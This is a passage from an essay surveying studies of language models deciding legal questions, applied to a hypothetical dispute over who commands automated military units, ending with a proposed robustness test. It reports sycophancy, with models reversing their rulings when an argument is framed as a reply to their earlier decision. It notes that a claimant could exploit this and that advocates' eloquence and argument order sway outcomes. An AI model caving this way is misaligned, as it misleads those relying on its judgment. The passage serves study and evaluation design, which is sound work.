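The most direct comparisons of models with judges reuse two earlier experiments on American federal judges. In one, 31 judges decided an appeal based on a real war crimes case from the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The researchers created four versions of the appeal by varying whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether precedent supported the lower court's decision. Sympathy influenced the judges, but precedent had little effect. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the same appeal to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and sympathy did not, as had been the case with law students.

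Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges by telling it to consider sympathy and asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule. According to their summary, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), it still dismissed the sympathetic facts as legally irrelevant. This is a problem for the idea that a machine should predict the courts, because a model that has learned law mostly from published opinions may predict what judges say they do rather than what they actually do.

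In the other experiment, *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2024) asked 61 federal judges to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied in a car accident case. The judges were to imagine that they sat in either Wyoming or South Dakota. One court had to use a fixed rule and the other an open-ended standard. Posner and Saran later gave the problem to GPT-5, which reached the legally correct result every time, compared with 52% of the time for the judges.

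With only two possible answers, the judges did about as well as chance. Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the law affected the judges' decisions. The comparison is slightly unfair to the judges, because an open-ended standard gives them some discretion, and they may have been using it deliberately in a decision that counted as an error. Even so, the result shows that a model can apply settled law to new facts more reliably than experienced judges working for 50 minutes. The strongest models of late 2026 are more than a year newer than GPT-5 and would presumably do at least as well.

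Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, tested what models do when a rule leads to an unjust result. In six experiments, they collected about 50,000 decisions from three models from 2024 and 2025 (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash), laypeople, and legal professionals, including judges. The people balanced the rule against justice. The models mostly followed whichever one their instructions mentioned, largely ignoring justice when told to follow the law and disregarding the rules when told to do justice. Asking the models to predict what judges would decide made them somewhat less rigid, but they remained far more rigid than people. In Posner and Saran's experiment, asking GPT-4o for such a prediction had not made it less rigid.

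A perfect score on the car accident problem is weak evidence of how a model would handle a constitutional crisis, because Klerman and Spamann chose a problem with a legally correct answer. A model with the same skill would correctly apply the order of succession in the 1947 Act, but the claimants dispute whether that order is constitutional, and there is no ruling on that question for it to follow.

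Rule-following matters much more when the law is clear and somebody powerful wants to break it. A system that applied the text regardless of sympathy would probably have refused President Yoon's order to close the South Korean National Assembly. But Katz and Zamir's results suggest that its response would depend on its instructions. If the army had told it to do whatever was just in an emergency, the system might have ignored the constitutional limit.

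### Asking the same question again

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, took 500 cases in which a US federal appeals court had split two to one. They had OpenAI's o1 model reduce each case to three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, and change the names so that other models would be less likely to recognise it. They then asked each of three models 20 times, in identical words, which side should win each case, using settings that make the answers as predictable as possible. They called a model unstable on a case if its 20 answers did not all favour the same side.

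Claude 3.5 Sonnet was unstable on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43% and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50.4%. The researchers also tested o1 on 50 of the questions, and it was unstable on 14. o1 reasons at length before it answers, but users cannot turn down its randomness. All four models date from 2024 and are far weaker than the strongest models of late 2026.

A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers that the same model had given to the same question and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The model had weighed the arguments differently each time. In one case, its answer depended on whether it thought a restriction on commercial speech went further than necessary. This is consistent with both answers being admissible but does not prove it. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme had told o1 to present both sides with equal strength, so some of its case summaries may have been more evenly balanced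 than the real cases.

Twenty attempts are also too few to detect rare reversals reliably. A model that gives a different answer once in 100 attempts has about an 82% chance of not doing so in 20. The true rates of instability were therefore probably higher than the measured ones.

This kind of instability could split an automated force. Suppose a model favors the Speaker in 70% of runs on the same evidence, and each of the air force's 40 automated units runs its own copy. About 28 units would follow the Speaker and 12 the Secretary. Engineers could prevent the split by running the model 101 times and sending every unit the majority answer, which would almost always be the Speaker, but this would not strengthen the Speaker's legal case.

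*Prompting from the bench* asked 15 models about 138 invented insurance disputes, such as whether a satellite navigation system is a car "accessory", and worded the question about each dispute in nine ways. One wording asked whether the policyholder was covered, another asked whether the model disagreed that he was covered, and two offered the same lettered options in opposite orders. The model gave the same verdict under all nine wordings in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute.

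That figure makes the best model look worse than it was. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, gave the same verdict under at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 of the 138 disputes. Some wordings would also confuse people, such as the one that asked whether the model disagreed that the policyholder was *not* covered. Most of the other 14 models were small, and the researchers had chosen models with little training beyond the basic stages. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how often the strongest models of late 2026 would change their answers.

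Under the simplest wording, three of the models gave the same verdict in all 138 disputes. Stability alone doesn't show that a model judges well, because a model that always answers "covered" will seem very stable on a test that varies only the wording, even if it ignores the facts.

### When one side has the better advocate

In a dispute over command, both claimants would send the system legal arguments. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, measured how far the quality of such arguments sways a model. They used 15 split appeals, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models wrote arguments for both sides of every case, and 20 model set-ups acted as judges, some of them the same model with more or less time to reason.

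The researchers assigned the advocates to sides at random, so each advocate would have won about half the time if the judges had responded only to the merits. Instead, the stronger advocate won between 58% and about 70% of the time on average, depending on the judge. The most persuasive advocate won even more often against the least persuasive one.

Suttle and Lillis also reversed the order of the two arguments to see whether the result changed. In a further trial, they had each judge decide a case without arguments, then showed it an argument for the other side. They sometimes included the judge's earlier decision in the conversation and sometimes left it out.

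| Judge model | Strongest advocate beat weakest | Result changed when order reversed | Switched after a one-sided argument | Switched when its earlier decision was also shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% | 11% | 55% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro in the last three columns) | 67% | 11% | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, without extended reasoning | 90% | 16% | 76% | 59% |
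| GPT-5 nano, with minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% | 77% |

GPT-5 nano, a small model, reversed more than half its decisions when only the order changed. It was probably choosing partly at random because it could not tell good arguments from bad ones, which may explain why it seems the hardest to sway in the first column.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually resisted an argument presented alone, but gave way about half the time when the same argument appeared as a reply to its own decision. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy. In a crisis, a claimant who lost the first ruling could exploit this tendency by objecting.

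A model should be open to argument, since a judge whom nobody can persuade has prejudged the case, but it should respond to legal substance rather than style. Suttle and Lillis tested this by giving some advocates a summary of the arguments that the real lawyers had used. Those advocates won slightly more often, so substance had a small effect. The order of the arguments, by contrast, should never affect the result.

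Nearly all of these models date from 2025, about a year before the strongest models of late 2026. The large models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI resisted a one-sided argument much better than small ones did when they saw it on its own. Newer models will therefore probably be harder to sway, but a system that controls aircraft would need to be much more consistent than a model that changes 11% of its decisions when the arguments are reordered.

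### Questions that divided the judges

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme also checked how often their three models agreed with the appeals courts. GPT-4o agreed 54% of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 53% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 46%, all close to chance. These low scores do not mean that the models reasoned badly, because in each case a competent lawyer, the dissenting judge, also disagreed with the ruling.

The models agreed with one another much more often, between 70% and 79% of the time. If each model sided with each party about equally often, those rates correspond to an average correlation of about 0.47 between their judgments. That is close to the 0.5 in the earlier example of four military suppliers, whose systems together were equivalent to only 1.6 independent judges. Some of the agreement may have come from o1's summaries, which could have tilted a question towards one side for every model. Even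 so, the result is reason to doubt that an air force would get several independent opinions by buying systems from several companies.

Newer models agree with courts far more often, at least on famous cases. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the facts of 110 split US Supreme Court decisions and asked them to answer the main legal question in each case. The models, which include Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.7, all date from about the middle of 2026, only a few months behind the strongest models of late 2026. On average, they gave the Court's answer 91% of the time. Always choosing the more common answer would have scored 57%.

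Zheng and colleagues attribute this mostly to memorization, because the Court had published all these decisions by June 2025 and the models had probably been trained on them. That is a good reason not to treat 91% as a measure of legal judgment. No court has yet decided whether the Speaker is an "Officer", so a model would have no ruling to reproduce. Its answer might instead reflect the view that more scholars hold.

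In a more useful test from the same experiment, Zheng and colleagues gave the models a profile of a judge's legal philosophy, without the judge's name, and asked how that judge would decide. The profile covered 14 points, such as whether the judge preferred text or purpose and whether the judge deferred to the government. When the judge had dissented, the models predicted the dissenting answer 41% of the time with the profile and 9% without it. The profile made them slightly worse at predicting judges in the majority, but their overall accuracy rose from 50% to 62%.

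This ability would help a system report how its answer depends on the method of interpretation. For example, it could tell commanders that a judge who relies on established practice would choose the Speaker, while one who relies on the law's purpose would choose the Secretary. But at 62% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, such reports would often be wrong. The models also missed most of the dissents, perhaps because the answer they remembered still influenced their output.

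Zheng and colleagues found some evidence that models can recognise disputed questions. They asked the models to label the legal philosophy in each opinion and offered "hard to say" as an option. All ten models chose it more often when three legally trained annotators had disagreed about the label. When designers allow an uncertain answer, models may therefore be less prone to what Gur-Arieh and colleagues call ambiguity collapse. However, the annotators were classifying opinions, and the question of who should win the case allowed only a yes or no answer.

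Two stable models can also give opposite answers. *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five leading models made 158,388 decisions about whether a company should break a contract for a better deal when it can fully compensate the other side. Legal scholars have argued about this for decades. In the basic version of the question, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, while Claude Opus 4.1, also from August 2025, recommended it 3.9% of the time.

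Neither figure shows that a model made a mistake, since respectable scholars defend each view. But a company that chose between the two models would also be choosing a theory of contract, probably without knowing it. Coan and Surden found that a model's answer on abortion could change depending on which of two descriptions of originalism it was given, and here the choice of supplier had a similar effect. If two suppliers' models differed as sharply over the word "Officer", the officials who bought the drones' software would have chosen the commander years before the attack.

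### What better models could cure

Some of these failures are ordinary errors, such as inventing legal authorities, and better engineering should reduce them. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites an evaluation in which commercial legal research tools fabricated information on 17% to 33% of queries. It also cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving invented authorities, 1,264 of them from 2026. The recent cases show that newer models have not ended the problem, but the rising number is not evidence that models are getting worse, because many more lawyers now use them.

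An invented precedent on the meaning of "Officer" could put the wrong person in command. Software can prevent many such errors by looking up every citation in a database before the system relies on it. Checking whether a real case supports the claim is harder, but that question usually has an answer.

Sensitivity to wording can also be at least partly corrected. Engineers can ask the same question in many ways and take the majority answer, or train models to ignore phrasing and respond to the law. He et al. rewrote the rules until the models agreed, but this changed what some of the rules required.

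Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, explain why such fixes may not be enough. They distinguish a reliability gap, where small changes to a prompt reverse the answer, from an epistemic gap, where a method does not measure what its users think it does. They use the example of a survey that asks breakfast cereal buyers how hot the surface of the sun is. A careful survey could produce nearly the same number every time and still be a poor way to measure the sun's temperature.

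Even a model that never misquoted a case, ignored the order of the arguments and gave the same answer under every wording would have to decide how much weight to give two centuries of practice against the danger of letting Congress supply the head of the executive. If the law fixes that weight, a better model is more likely to find it, as Dworkin would have expected. Otherwise, the model's answer is a stable preference, and improving the model would not make it a legal fact.

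Better models can't remove legal indeterminacy, but they may reduce legal uncertainty by showing that some questions are less open than they seem. In the dispute over the Illinois National Guard, for example, a model that searched the statute for neglected phrases might have found the argument about "regular forces" on the first day.

University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that Posner said in an April 2026 lecture that he would rather have a person than a language model decide cases that could go either way, because people can argue with a person's decision. His point is strongest when the person has time to explain the decision and others can appeal it, but neither may be possible in the first hour of a crisis.

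### A test for disputed command

None of these experiments used a dispute over command, but their methods could be used to test models on one. Examiners would start with perhaps 30 disputes. The law would be clear in some, as when a general annuls the constitution, and open in others, like the succession dispute and the unread resignation letters. Examiners would also move each real dispute to an invented country with different titles for its offices. If a model chose the Speaker in the American version but not the Speaker's counterpart in the invented one, it would probably be repeating text about the American dispute from its training data.

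The examiners would then change one detail at a time. Some changes should not affect who commands, while others should reverse the answer, so a model that always names the same claimant would get some cases wrong.

| Change | What a sound system should do |
|---|---|
| Ask the question in different words | Keep its answer |
| Swap the claimants' names or political parties, but not their offices | Keep its answer |
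| Reverse the order of the two briefs | Keep its answer |
| Replace a plain brief with a more eloquent one that makes the same points | Keep its answer |
| Add a brief with a new legal argument | Change its answer only if it can explain why the argument matters |
| Have the Speaker take the oath without resigning from Congress | Reject the Speaker's claim |
| Add a final Supreme Court judgment for the Secretary | Obey the Secretary |

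Swapping the political parties is especially important because the succession clause is the same whether the Speaker is a Democrat and the Secretary a Republican or the reverse. A model that supported the Speaker only when the Speaker belonged to one party would be unfit to control weapons, however good its legal arguments were.

Examiners should test the system with no briefs, with each claimant's brief alone, and with both together. The one-sided tests matter because one claimant may reach the system before the other. Skilled and unskilled advocates should each write briefs for both sides, so that the examiners can separate the quality of the writing from the strength of the case.

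Ten wordings, two assignments of names and parties, two orders and four brief conditions make 160 versions of each dispute. If the examiners put each version five times to each of six models from different companies, they would need 144,000 answers for 30 disputes, slightly fewer than in the contract experiment.

The examiners could report how often each model was right on the clear disputes, but they should not report accuracy on the open ones. For those, they could report how often irrelevant changes reversed the model's answer, how often its answer was that the law was unsettled, and whether it gave that answer more often on the questions that divided a panel of lawyers.

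Suppose three of the six models always named the Speaker and the other three always named the Secretary. All six would pass every stability check, but the government's choice of supplier would determine who commanded its drones. If all six named the Speaker, that would be stronger evidence for the Speaker than one model's answer, but not six times as strong, because the models' answers would be correlated.

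The results would apply only to the versions the examiners tested. Google retired Gemini 3 Pro before Suttle and Lillis finished their experiments, so they had to switch to its successor and repeat some trials. An air force would also have to repeat trials every time a supplier updated the model in its drones.
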